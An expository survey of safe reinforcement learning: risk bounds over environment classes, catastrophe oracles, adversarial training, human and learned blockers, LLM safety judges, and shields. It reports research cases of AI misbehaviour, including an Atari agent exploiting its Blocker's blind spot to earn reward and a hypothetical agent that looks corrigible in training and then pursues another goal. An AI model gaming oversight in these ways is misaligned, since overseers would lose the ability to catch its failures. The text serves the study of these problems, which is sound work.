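- On average under a prior: the sum of w(e) × R(π, e) over M is at most δ, where w(e) is the probability that the designer assigns to e beforehand.
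- In the true member with stated confidence: whichever e in M is the true one, a learner that receives data from it will, with probability at least 1 − β, choose a policy whose risk in e is at most δ.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare the worst case with the average for finite classes of environments. In their running example, a player must guess which of a deck's two card types has more copies. Suppose the deck has three cards, the player must guess after one draw, and a wrong guess counts as unsafe. A player who names the type just drawn has a risk of 1/3, whichever type has more copies.

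Now suppose the player believes with probability 3/4 that type 2 is the common one. Bordais and Raskin calculate that after drawing a card of type 1, the player should still believe this with probability 3/5. The policy with the lowest average risk therefore ignores the draw and always guesses type 2. Its average risk is 1/4, which is lower than 1/3, but it always fails if type 1 is the common one.

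A bound on the average risk limits the risk in each environment only loosely. If the average risk is at most δ, the risk in an environment e with prior probability w(e) is at most δ/w(e). With δ = 1%, disaster could therefore be certain in an environment to which the designer gave a probability of 1%. But if the average risk is zero and every environment in the class has positive prior probability, the risk is zero in each of them, so almost-sure safety does not depend on the exact prior.

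Bordais and Raskin also prove that the lowest achievable worst-case risk equals the lowest achievable average risk under the least favorable prior. In the card game with one draw, that prior gives each deck a probability of 1/2, and both risks are 1/3. A designer who wants protection in every environment in the class can therefore think of it as protection against the worst choice of prior.

### Confidence from data

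*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) takes the third approach. Its "Seldonian" algorithms start from a policy already in use and look for a better one. The user supplies a tolerated risk, a confidence level and a function that marks undesirable histories. With at least the stated confidence, the algorithm changes the policy only if the new policy's risk is within the tolerance.

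With 95% confidence that a policy's risk of an unsafe run is at most 0.1%, there can still be a 5% chance that misleading data lead the learner to a bad policy, whose risk has no limit. Before the data arrive, the overall chance of an unsafe run could therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. When an unsafe run would be a catastrophe, the confidence level may matter more than the risk bound.

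Strong claims of this kind also require a lot of data. By the same calculation as for testing a learned formula in the previous section, supporting a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent test runs without a violation. An algorithm that tests 20 candidate policies has more chances to accept an unsafe one by luck. The 2017 paper therefore divides the permitted error among the tests, which in this example raises the requirement to 5,989 runs without a violation per candidate.

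*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares these guarantees with bounds on an expected value, which are tighter on average but permit occasional violations. It adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the policies it produces and cannot regulate one that someone else trained.

Sometimes the policy will run in an environment from which the learner has no data, such as a ward that opens next year. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) assumes that this environment comes from the same unknown distribution as those in the training sample. It bounds, with a stated confidence, the probability that a policy performs below a certain level there. The designer can ignore the worst environments in the sample, which allows a higher performance level but increases the probability of falling short of it.

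### The order of quantifiers

Two claims about a class can sound alike but differ greatly in strength:

- For every environment in M, there is a policy that is safe in it.
- There is a policy that is safe in every environment in M.

Suppose M has two members. In one, giving a dose at step 1 causes a collapse, while in the other, waiting at step 1 does. Each environment has a safe policy, so the claim that begins "for every environment" is true. But a policy that gives the dose with probability p has a risk of p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. One of these risks is always at least 1/2, so no policy is safe in both. The weaker claim helps a designer only if they can find out which environment is the true one before the agent has to act.

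The card game with unlimited draws is another example. For every positive δ, some policy has a risk of at most δ with both decks, because the player can draw until a misleading sample is sufficiently unlikely. But no single policy has a risk below every positive δ, because its risk would have to be zero and any finite sample can be misleading.

In an unrestricted class, the order matters much less. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, treat a requirement as a game between a system and its environment. They call a requirement realizable if one system satisfies it in every possible environment, and weakly realizable if some system, possibly a different one for each environment, satisfies it in each deterministic environment. The two are equivalent for all requirements that arise in practice. The proof uses a theorem about infinite games,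 which says that one of the two players has a winning strategy. If the system has no winning strategy, the environment has one, and an environment that follows it defeats every system. A restricted class may not contain that environment, which is why the order matters in the example with two members.

### Verdicts on observations alone

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019) describes a learner that can consult a catastrophe oracle, a person or system that labels histories. The post assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic history in any environment. This is the strong order of quantifiers, in which one policy must be safe in every environment, and the post places no limit on the environments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that no policy can satisfy this assumption if the oracle judges only by observations and the environment can do anything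 computable.

Suppose the verdict depends only on observations, and at least one finite sequence of them counts as unsafe whatever follows. For the dispenser, this could be the single observation "collapse". Let e* be the environment that produces exactly this sequence, whatever the agent does. It is computable because it only outputs a fixed list. Every policy π observes this sequence in e* with probability 1, so R(π, e*) = 1. If e* belongs to M, no policy is safe in every environment in M for any δ below 1.

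Reordering the quantifiers does not help, because no policy is safe in e*. Averaging does not solve the problem either, because every policy's average risk is at least w(e*). Worst-case risk also becomes useless for comparing policies, since it is 100% for both a careful dispenser and one that gives a dose at every step.

Abadi and colleagues had observed more generally that a requirement on a program is unrealizable exactly when it constrains the environment. For a safety property, this means that the environment can bring about the bad event. "No collapse ever occurs" is such a requirement, because the dispenser does not fully control whether a collapse occurs.

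Shah described two ways out. One is to limit what the environment can do, and the other is to let the verdict depend on the agent's actions as well as the outcome. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's oracle already sees both. But Shah was concerned with how such an oracle would have to judge in practice. It would presumably ask whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause something bad. A policy could then pass despite a catastrophe that the agent could not have foreseen. This is a weaker aim than never letting a catastrophe happen, and Shah thought the post should have made it explicit. The two commenters agreed that the oracle must decide whether the agent is accountable.

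### Limiting the environment

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) study how to find a suitable limit on the environment. In their example, a system receives the signals "request" and "cancel" and can send "grant". It must eventually grant every request, but it may not send a grant immediately after a cancel or after another grant. An environment that sends "cancel" at every step makes this impossible.

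Assuming that "cancel" never occurs would solve the problem, but a system designed under that assumption could ignore the signal. It is enough to make the much weaker assumption that every request is eventually followed by a step without a cancel. Even weaker assumptions also work, and the paper shows that in some cases there is no unique weakest one. The paper also requires that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, so that the assumption does not implicitly restrict the system.

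The dispenser's rules raise the same problem, even though they take actions into account and "no collapse" does not. Each rule alone is easy to obey in any environment. A dispenser that never gives a dose obeys rule A, and one that gives a dose at every step obeys rule B. But if alarms may come at any time, no policy obeys both. As the first section showed, alarms at steps 1, 2 and 3 make this impossible, because the first two force a dose at step 2 and rule A then forbids answering the third. In an environment that produces these alarms whatever the dispenser does, every policy has a risk of 1, including those that choose actions at random.

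Now let M contain only environments in which alarms are at least three steps apart, whatever the dispenser does. A policy that gives a dose at every alarm and at no other time obeys both rules. It answers each alarm at once, as rule B requires, and its doses are at least three steps apart, which satisfies rule A. This policy is surely safe in every member of M, and it needs no prior, data or knowledge of the probabilities.

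A minimum gap of two steps between alarms would not be enough. If alarms sound at steps 1, 3 and 5, rule B requires a dose at step 1 or 2, another at step 3 or 4, and a third at step 5 or 6. Under rule A, the third dose must come at least six steps after the first, but rule B allows at most five steps between them, from step 1 to step 6.

Safety is also possible under a weaker assumption than a gap of three steps. A dispenser that waits one step after an alarm before giving the dose can also handle two alarms in a row, because one dose is enough for both. It is safe whenever alarms come singly or in adjacent pairs that start at least three steps apart. This class is larger, but the dispenser responds more slowly when an alarm comes alone.

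The guarantee covers only the environments in M. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) makes the general point that a system designed under an assumption guarantees nothing on histories that violate it. In the environment from the first section, an alarm sounds with probability at least 0.2 at every step, so any three given steps all have alarms with probability at least 0.008. When this happens in a block of three consecutive steps, every policy breaks a rule. The probability of this in at least one of the first ten such blocks is at least 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%, and in an endless run it is certain to happen eventually.

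Policies that are equally safe within the class can also fail in different ways outside it. If alarms sound at steps 1 and 2, the policy that gives a dose on every alarm breaks rule A and risks an overdose. A modified version that never gives a dose when rule A forbids it would break rule B instead and leave the second alarm unanswered. The two versions behave identically when alarms are at least three steps apart, so the hospital can't use the safety claim for M to choose between them. It must decide which rule it would rather see broken.

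## Oracles that label histories as catastrophic

When nobody can write a rule for deciding which histories are catastrophic, a learner can consult a catastrophe oracle, which labels them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this model in May 2016. With unlimited access to a correct oracle, a learner can in principle avoid catastrophes in every environment. Real oracles are slow and make mistakes, so researchers have since experimented with using fewer labels or replacing the oracle with a trained classifier.

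### Christiano's model

Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which yields a finite history and a reward between 0 and 1. For the dispenser, an episode might be one night at a patient's bedside. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which an episode consists of one input and one response. The model makes these assumptions:

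- During training, the oracle can label any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones. Training can therefore begin before the agent has ever acted.
- While it acts, the agent cannot consult the oracle, because there is no time for a person to review each proposed action.
- A single catastrophic history in a real episode means that the learner has failed.
- Some policy never produces a catastrophic history, whatever the environment does.

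A learner is judged separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on its total reward if none occurs, so it can't compensate for a catastrophe by earning more reward. The probability covers all real episodes, including the early ones, when the learner still knows little. The learner's reward is compared with that of the best policy in some class that never makes a catastrophic decision.

Christiano also describes a batch version, in which the learner first receives many training episodes. Catastrophes in these episodes carry no penalty, and the learner is judged only on reward and the probability of a catastrophe at test time. This version suits an agent that trains in a simulator, and most of the experiments below resemble it.

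### What the oracle has to judge

Christiano says that the oracle should label a history catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations are plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

These conditions combine the previous section's two remedies for verdicts that no policy can satisfy. The verdict depends on the agent's actions, and the agent is allowed to fail on observations that nobody could expect it to handle. In effect, the oracle's labels determine case by case which environments belong to the class. Suppose the dispenser's sensor switches between "quiet" and "collapse" at every step for an hour. An oracle could treat this as implausible because no patient behaves that way, but sensors do break, and a hospital might reasonably expect the dispenser to cope with a broken one.

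An oracle of this kind would probably prevent only foreseeable catastrophes. In the comments on Christiano's post, rmoehn gave a reason to accept that narrower aim. An agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would have an incentive to spend a lot of resources predicting and preparing for disasters, which would distract it from its task.

Shah called the narrower aim "robust corrigibility". A corrigible agent accepts correction and helps people stay in control. Shah at first doubted that such an agent would need separate training against catastrophes, since even one with low ability should know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without worst-case training, an agent might look corrigible during training and then pursue an unintended goal after deployment, and Shah accepted this point.

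In an unrestricted class of environments, only the narrower aim is achievable, but it leaves out some harms. For example, if the dispenser gives a correct dose from a contaminated batch and the patient collapses, the oracle should not label the history catastrophic. What an agent "could have known" is also unclear. The label depends only on the history, so two agents with the same history get the same label even if one knew much more about medicine. The oracle therefore needs a fixed standard, such as what a competent agent would infer from those observations. The standard must also cover willful ignorance. If the dispenser can check a batch number, failing to check must count as a bad decision, because otherwise an agent could escape blame by not looking.

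A person may be a good enough oracle for a weak system, but Christiano warns that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. The judge should therefore be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team also needs a solution to the informed oversight problem, which is how to evaluate an action when the agent may know things about it that the judge does not. Otherwise, the agent learns to avoid only the catastrophes its judge can recognize.

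### Hardening a learner

Christiano's procedure for "hardening" works with any online learning algorithm, meaning one that updates its policy as episodes arrive. Before each real episode, the designer does the following:

1. Run the current agent in every possible environment and show each resulting history to the oracle.
2. If any history is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
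3. If none is, let the real episode begin.

The procedure works only if step 2 does not repeat forever. Christiano states that the number of repetitions is at most the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. To fill in the reasoning, let K be the number of invented catastrophes and T the number of real episodes.

- In each invented catastrophe, the learner scores −1. A policy that is never catastrophic would have scored at least 0, so the learner falls behind it by at least 1.
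- In each real episode, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can catch up by at most 1.
- After K invented catastrophes and T real episodes, the learner is therefore behind by at least K − T.
- Assume that the learner is competent, in the sense that its regret against the best catastrophe-free policy over n episodes is at most B(n), where B(n) grows more slowly than n.

Together these give K − T ≤ B(K + T), or K ≤ T + B(K + T). Because B grows slowly, this inequality limits K. If B(n) = 10√n, for example, 100 real episodes require at most 300 invented catastrophes, since 100 + 10√400 = 300.

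The argument fails if every policy is catastrophic in some environment, because no catastrophe-free policy then exists for comparison. If the oracle labeled every history that contains a collapse as catastrophic, the search would always find one and the real episode would never begin. It is also a strong assumption that the learner is competent, because the search always selects the environments where the learner does worst. If the agent's behavior is random, running it once in each environment may miss a mistake that it makes only occasionally.

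If the agent is deterministic and the search finds no catastrophic history, then no environment can produce one in the next episode. The agent is therefore surely safe in every environment, and this guarantee requires no assumption about which environments are likely.

This is impractical because the search takes too long. A deterministic agent's actions follow from its observations, so the search only has to try every sequence of observations. With the dispenser's three observations and an episode of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 sequences. A person who spent ten seconds judging each history would need about 1,100 years for one complete search, and every real episode requires at least one. A program that judged a million histories per second would finish in about an hour, but for 40 steps it would need about 385,000 years. If the designer knew a finite automaton for the rule, one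 check could cover many histories, but the oracle is meant for cases in which nobody has such a rule.

### An adversary instead of a search

Christiano suggests replacing the search with a game. The agent chooses the actions, and an adversary chooses the observations and wins if the oracle labels the resulting history catastrophic. When the adversary wins, the history enters the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with +1. When the adversary loses, it receives −1. The real episode begins once the adversary has lost N games in a row.

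This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system learns from examples that an adversary has chosen to make it fail. A good adversary can find failures with much less searching. Against the dispenser, it might soon learn to sound three alarms in a row instead of trying billions of sequences. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano sees serious problems with the approach and does not expect it to be enough on its own.

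N losses in a row by the adversary are weak evidence. By the previous section's calculation for test runs, they show with 95% confidence only that the adversary wins less than about 3/N of its games, since (1 − 3/N)ᴺ is about 5%. After 1,000 losses, this bound is about 0.3%. It also doesn't cover situations that the adversary never tries.

Random tests on real cases have the same limit. If people check 30,000 randomly chosen outputs of a system and find no catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 catastrophes over 100 million uses.

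A designer who has some idea which inputs lead to catastrophe can do much better. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, considers a learner that must choose among several policies. Each policy has a risk distribution, which is the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs. The learner has a guess at this distribution that contains "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least 1/a times its probability under the true risk distribution, for some known number a.

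In a simple case, if a policy is ever catastrophic, its risk distribution covers only inputs on which it fails. Each input drawn from the guess therefore exposes a failure with probability at least 1/a, however rare such inputs are in normal use. If a = 100, 299 draws without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence that the policy has no catastrophic inputs. The post concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and input may be very hard to find. It also notes that failures during training must be harmless, which would no longer hold if the system escaped its simulation.

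### Human blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested human oversight in three Atari games. The agent was not allowed a single catastrophe, even at the start of training, so a person watched it play in slow motion and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent also received a penalty. Unlike in Christiano's model, the human judged each proposed action during the run.

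After about 4.5 hours, the researchers used the human's decisions to train a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate them. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. In a comment on Christiano's post, avturchin later suggested a similar component that would learn to predict the oracle's answers and replace it when there was no time to ask.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing it, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate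 fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At that rate, the agent still has about a 10% chance of dying at least once in 1,000 frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen for its opponent to kill it, and the Blocker didn't intervene, probably because it had seen few similar images. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the new Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that earns reward from catastrophes in effect searches for the Blocker's mistakes, so even a few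 wrong labels can matter a great deal.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it forgot what it had learned. After it had avoided the bottom of the screen for a while, continued training changed its policy until it went there again. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped training and made the agent always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. A learner that forgets like this is not competent in the sense that the hardening argument requires. Christiano's procedure would catch the forgetting before the next episode, but only by searching all environments again.

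The study includes a formula for the human time needed:

time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio of 166 was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. After training, the agent attempted them less often and the ratio rose to about 100,000, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

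### Dangers in unseen environments

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied whether agents that learn about a danger in some environments avoid it in others. Each environment was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. Entering the lava was a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. The training and test grids came from the same distribution, and the agent trained in simulation, where it could enter the lava without harm.

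Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still entered the lava in some new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions each reduced the number of catastrophes. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with this classifier solved fewer new grids than those without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe actions.

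Neither averaging nor voting among networks helped much in the harder game CoinRun, where the agent jumps over pits of lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because of the longer delay between mistake and catastrophe. In the grid, the agent enters lava one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun it lands in lava several steps after a bad jump and cannot change course in the air. Disagreement among five networks helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when there were only ten training levels. It was less useful for predicting one ten steps ahead, when a warning would give a person more time to intervene.

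Delay also makes it difficult to label single actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe. Disaster is unavoidable once the agent enters the chain, even though the final action looks like the mistake. An oracle that judges whole histories only has to establish that the agent made a catastrophic decision somewhere, and the learner must then work out which decision it was.

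Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action was the mistake. Their method stores that action and the state in a table and forbids the agent from repeating the action in that state. Several agents can share the table, so each learns from the others' mistakes. The method has a weaker aim than Christiano's because it allows the first catastrophe of each kind.

### Labels for imagined behavior

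Christiano's oracle can judge invented histories, so in principle a learner can find out about a danger without encountering it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for this called ReQueST. It learns a model of the environment from recorded behavior and uses the model to generate imaginary runs. A user labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST uses the labels to train a model of the user's goals, and the agent plans with that model.

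To choose a run τ to show the user, ReQueST maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how informative the run would be and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model of the environment. The method uses four versions of J, which favor runs with uncertain labels, high predicted reward, low predicted reward or new situations. Runs with high predicted reward can reveal behavior that the agent wrongly believes to be good.

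The weight λ plays a role similar to Christiano's plausibility condition, since a large λ keeps the imaginary runs realistic. The best value depended on the task. In a navigation task where the test began far from the training area, the method found the danger only when it ignored plausibility. In a car racing game, only realistic runs worked well. Reddy and colleagues note that users may struggle to interpret and label unrealistic images.

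In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and started its test in the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states without visiting them, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only from real experience in the training environment did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. The "user" was a program that knew the correct labels, so these experiments did not test human judgment.

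Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with people. The agent moved through a three-dimensional arena with a first-person view and had to collect up to three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for a model of how it behaves. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching short videos of imagined events and drawing curves that showed how good or bad each moment was.

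The ReQueST agent had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell off the edge more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training accidents were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

In another version, a standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. That agent pushed the blocks apart to get the maximum reward and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, which learned its goals from the contractors' curves, could do the task.

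Rahtz and colleagues state that their method requires people to recognize unsafe states, or at least states close to them. Some dangers give little warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. Future systems might also tamper with their equipment in ways that people cannot recognize, the problem Christiano raised about human oracles. The model of the contractors' judgments received only one image at a time, so it could learn that the edge is dangerous but not a rule like the minimum interval between doses.

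### Adversarial training against an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested Christiano's adversarial approach on a simple language task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a project Christiano had proposed. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the addition counted as a "catastrophe" if it introduced a physical injury. A classifier had to detect and reject such sentences. Human contractors labelled the examples. They could review tens of thousands in training, but not the hundreds of millions of outputs that a deployed system might produce.

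The researchers trained the first classifier on labeled excerpts of fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injurious examples that it failed to detect, and another language model paraphrased them to produce more. In a final round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far.

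Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool but did not eliminate its failures:

| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The remaining failures were also less blatant. The first classifier accepted a line of dialogue that made clear a character had lost a hand. In a small sample of the final classifier's failures, the worst only implied that a character's father was dead. But the researchers found more serious failures than the contractors did, so the contractors' results understate what a stronger adversary could achieve.

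Ziegler and colleagues could hardly measure any difference between their classifiers on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and an intermediate one missed three. By the same reasoning as for zero failures, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.26% for two misses and 0.32% for three, so the test cannot show which classifier is safer. Finding one miss by random search would have required about 50,000 labeled examples, while a contractor with the tool needed less than half an hour.

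Much of the low miss rate came from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any continuation that scored 0.2% or higher for injury, so they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly reduced the quality of the stories, because the language model could try again. But an agent that controls a machine may not have a harmless alternative, and the dispenser can't avoid danger by always refusing to act.

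### Language models as judges

By 2026, researchers commonly used language models to judge the safety of agents that search the web, edit files or operate software. The model receives the full record of a run and labels it safe or unsafe, much like Christiano's oracle. It is far cheaper than a human judge, but it may need a lot of help.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-4.1, a description of the violation to look for and of the type of attack the agent faced. It also tells the judge that certain messages in the record are forged. An oracle for unforeseen catastrophes would not have this information.

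Judges also differ in what information they are given. In *Risky-Bench*, the judge reads any private reasoning by the agent and looks for inconsistencies between it and the agent's actions. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the judge is not shown hidden reasoning, and only actions that the agent carried out can make a run unsafe. The second approach is closer to a verdict on histories, which contain only observations and actions. Where a program can check for a violation, for example from the arguments of a command, the study uses the program instead of the judge. It excludes a run from its results if the judge cannot reach a decision and no violation is known. If the excluded runs are unsafe more often than the rest, the reported rate of unsafe behavior will be too low.

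A judge also needs rules about user consent and speculative risks. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tells a judge to assess separately whether the agent stayed within its instructions and whether it did anything unsafe. Under these rules, the user's consent does not make an unsafe action safe, and the judge should not object to a harmless action just because some harm is conceivable. The judge must still decide where conceivable harm becomes unacceptable risk, which resembles the foreseeability question in Christiano's model.

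*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tests one small automatic judge on six collections of labelled agent runs. One of them, *ATBench* (2026), contains 1,000 runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. Its runs average nine turns, and some dangers appear only long after their cause. Software and language models filtered the runs, and people then checked all of them. The other collections include runs in which an agent may have followed malicious instructions hidden in its data.

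One of the study's judges was Qwen3Guard-4B, a freely available model that detects harmful content in text. Its macro-F1 score ranged from 34.6% to 45.9% across the six collections and averaged 40.8%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe". Each F1 score combines how many of the runs with that label the judge finds and how often it is right when it uses the label.

Qwen3Guard-4B scored 36.3% on *ATBench*, where a judge that called every run safe would score 33.5% and one that guessed by coin toss would score about 50%. It was therefore little use as an oracle for these runs. Other language models may not do as badly, because Qwen3Guard-4B is small and was built to detect harmful text, whereas the harm in an agent's run often comes from a sequence of ordinary commands. The collections also follow different safety policies, so a judge that agrees with the labels in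 one may disagree with those in another.

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its labels with those of human experts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) does this for GPT-4o on 250 computer tasks and two agents. It measures both how often the judge agrees with the experts and what share of the unsafe runs it detects. Agreement alone can be misleading when unsafe runs are rare. If only 10 of 250 runs are unsafe, a judge that labels every run safe agrees with the experts 96% of the time but misses every unsafe run.

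Researchers can also test a judge without collecting expert labels. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a correct run, introduces a known fault and asks the judge which version is better. This can reveal whether the judge prefers longer runs, misses calls to nonexistent tools or overlooks wrong values in commands. Overlooking a wrong value would be a serious defect in an oracle for the dispenser if that value were the size of a dose.

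## Computing a safe policy when the possible environments are known

If a designer can specify which histories are unsafe and describe every environment the agent might face, a computer can often find a safe policy before the agent takes its first action, or prove that none exists. The standard method treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment.

### A game against the environment

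The game combines two finite automata. The first, the rule automaton, reads the history and tracks how close the agent is to breaking a rule, as in the second section. The second tracks which observations the environment can produce next. At each step, the environment picks one of these observations, the agent picks an action, and both automata update. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever reaches the "violated" state.

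Treating the environment as an adversary is useful because a designer often knows which observations are possible but not how probable they are, though it may seem too pessimistic, since a patient does not time alarms to defeat the dispenser. An agent that wins against every possible sequence of observations is surely safe in every environment that produces only those sequences, whatever their probabilities.

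Suppose that alarms are always at least three steps apart. The environment's automaton then only has to count the steps until the next possible alarm. Rules A and B together need five states and this count has three values, but only eight combinations can occur if all the violated ones count as one. The computer now removes every state from which the environment can force a violation:

1. Remove "violated".
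2. Remove any state in which some possible observation leaves the agent without an action that leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

In symbols, W₀ contains every state except "violated", and

Wₖ₊₁ = {g in Wₖ : for every observation o possible in g, some action leads to a state in Wₖ}.

In a finite game, this sequence stops shrinking at some set W, the winning region. A surely safe policy exists exactly when the starting state is in W. After each observation, the policy may take any action that leads to a state in W. A designer can't safely allow any other action, because it would let the environment force a violation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) states that building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states.

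For the dispenser, the result is:

| Rule state at the start of a step | Next possible alarm | Permitted without an alarm | Permitted on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | now | wait | give or wait |
| Ready, dose due now | in two steps | give | – |
| Two waits left | in two steps | wait | – |
| Two waits left | in one step | wait | – |
| One wait left | in one step | wait | – |
| One wait left | now | wait | wait |
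| Two waits left | now | removed | removed |
| Violated | – | removed | removed |

The first pass of step 2 removes the state with two waits left and an alarm possible now. If an alarm sounds there, rule B requires a dose at this step or the next, and rule A forbids both. The second pass removes nothing, so the other six states form the winning region.

The dispenser must therefore wait whenever no alarm is pending. Even in "ready", a dose would lead to the state that the first pass removed, from which the dispenser could not answer an immediate alarm in time. That dose breaks neither rule when given, so a monitor that only looks for violations would allow it.

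The dispenser has a choice only when an alarm sounds in "ready", when it can give the dose at once or one step later. If it delays and the next alarm comes exactly three steps after the previous one, it has one wait left and must delay again.

When the minimum gap between alarms is only two steps, the algorithm removes one state per pass, and none remain after five passes. This confirms the earlier finding that alarms at steps 1, 3 and 5 defeat every policy.

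### Shields

The winning region does not determine which permitted action is best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) let a learner choose and use the winning region as a shield, a component that removes forbidden actions at each step. A learning dispenser could then find out whether patients do better with immediate or delayed doses, without breaking a rule while it learns.

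A shield can also act after the learner, replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones. This works even for a policy that has finished training. However, the shield must stay in place permanently, because the learner may never stop proposing forbidden actions.

One of the paper's examples is a 100-liter water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second, and up to 1 liter flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 liters, which would fill the tank from 94. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

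Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties:

- Correctness: in any environment that fits the designer's description, the agent never breaks the rule, and the shield always leaves it at least one action.
- Minimal interference: the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the description would make a later violation possible, whatever the agent did next.

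Neither property depends on how the learner works. Algorithms that converge to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, provided the learner can observe both the shield's memory and the environment's state. In a driving simulation, a shielded learner never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues see the need for a model as the main drawback but argue that it is unavoidable. The model can be coarse, since it needs no probabilities, but if it is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. In their construction, the agent wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. Two alarms in a row, which the model rules out, would therefore leave the dispenser free to do anything for the rest of the run.

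*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for repairing the model during operation. In its example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The model assumes that these two conditions never coincide. If they do, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what it observed. If no policy can then satisfy the rules, it weakens the rules too. For the dispenser, software could end up deciding whether to relax rule A or rule B, a decision that should belong to the hospital.

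### Violation budgets

When no policy can rule out a violation, as with collapses in the environment from the first section, a designer may accept any policy whose risk is at most some threshold p. Whether an action is acceptable then depends on the risks the agent has already taken.

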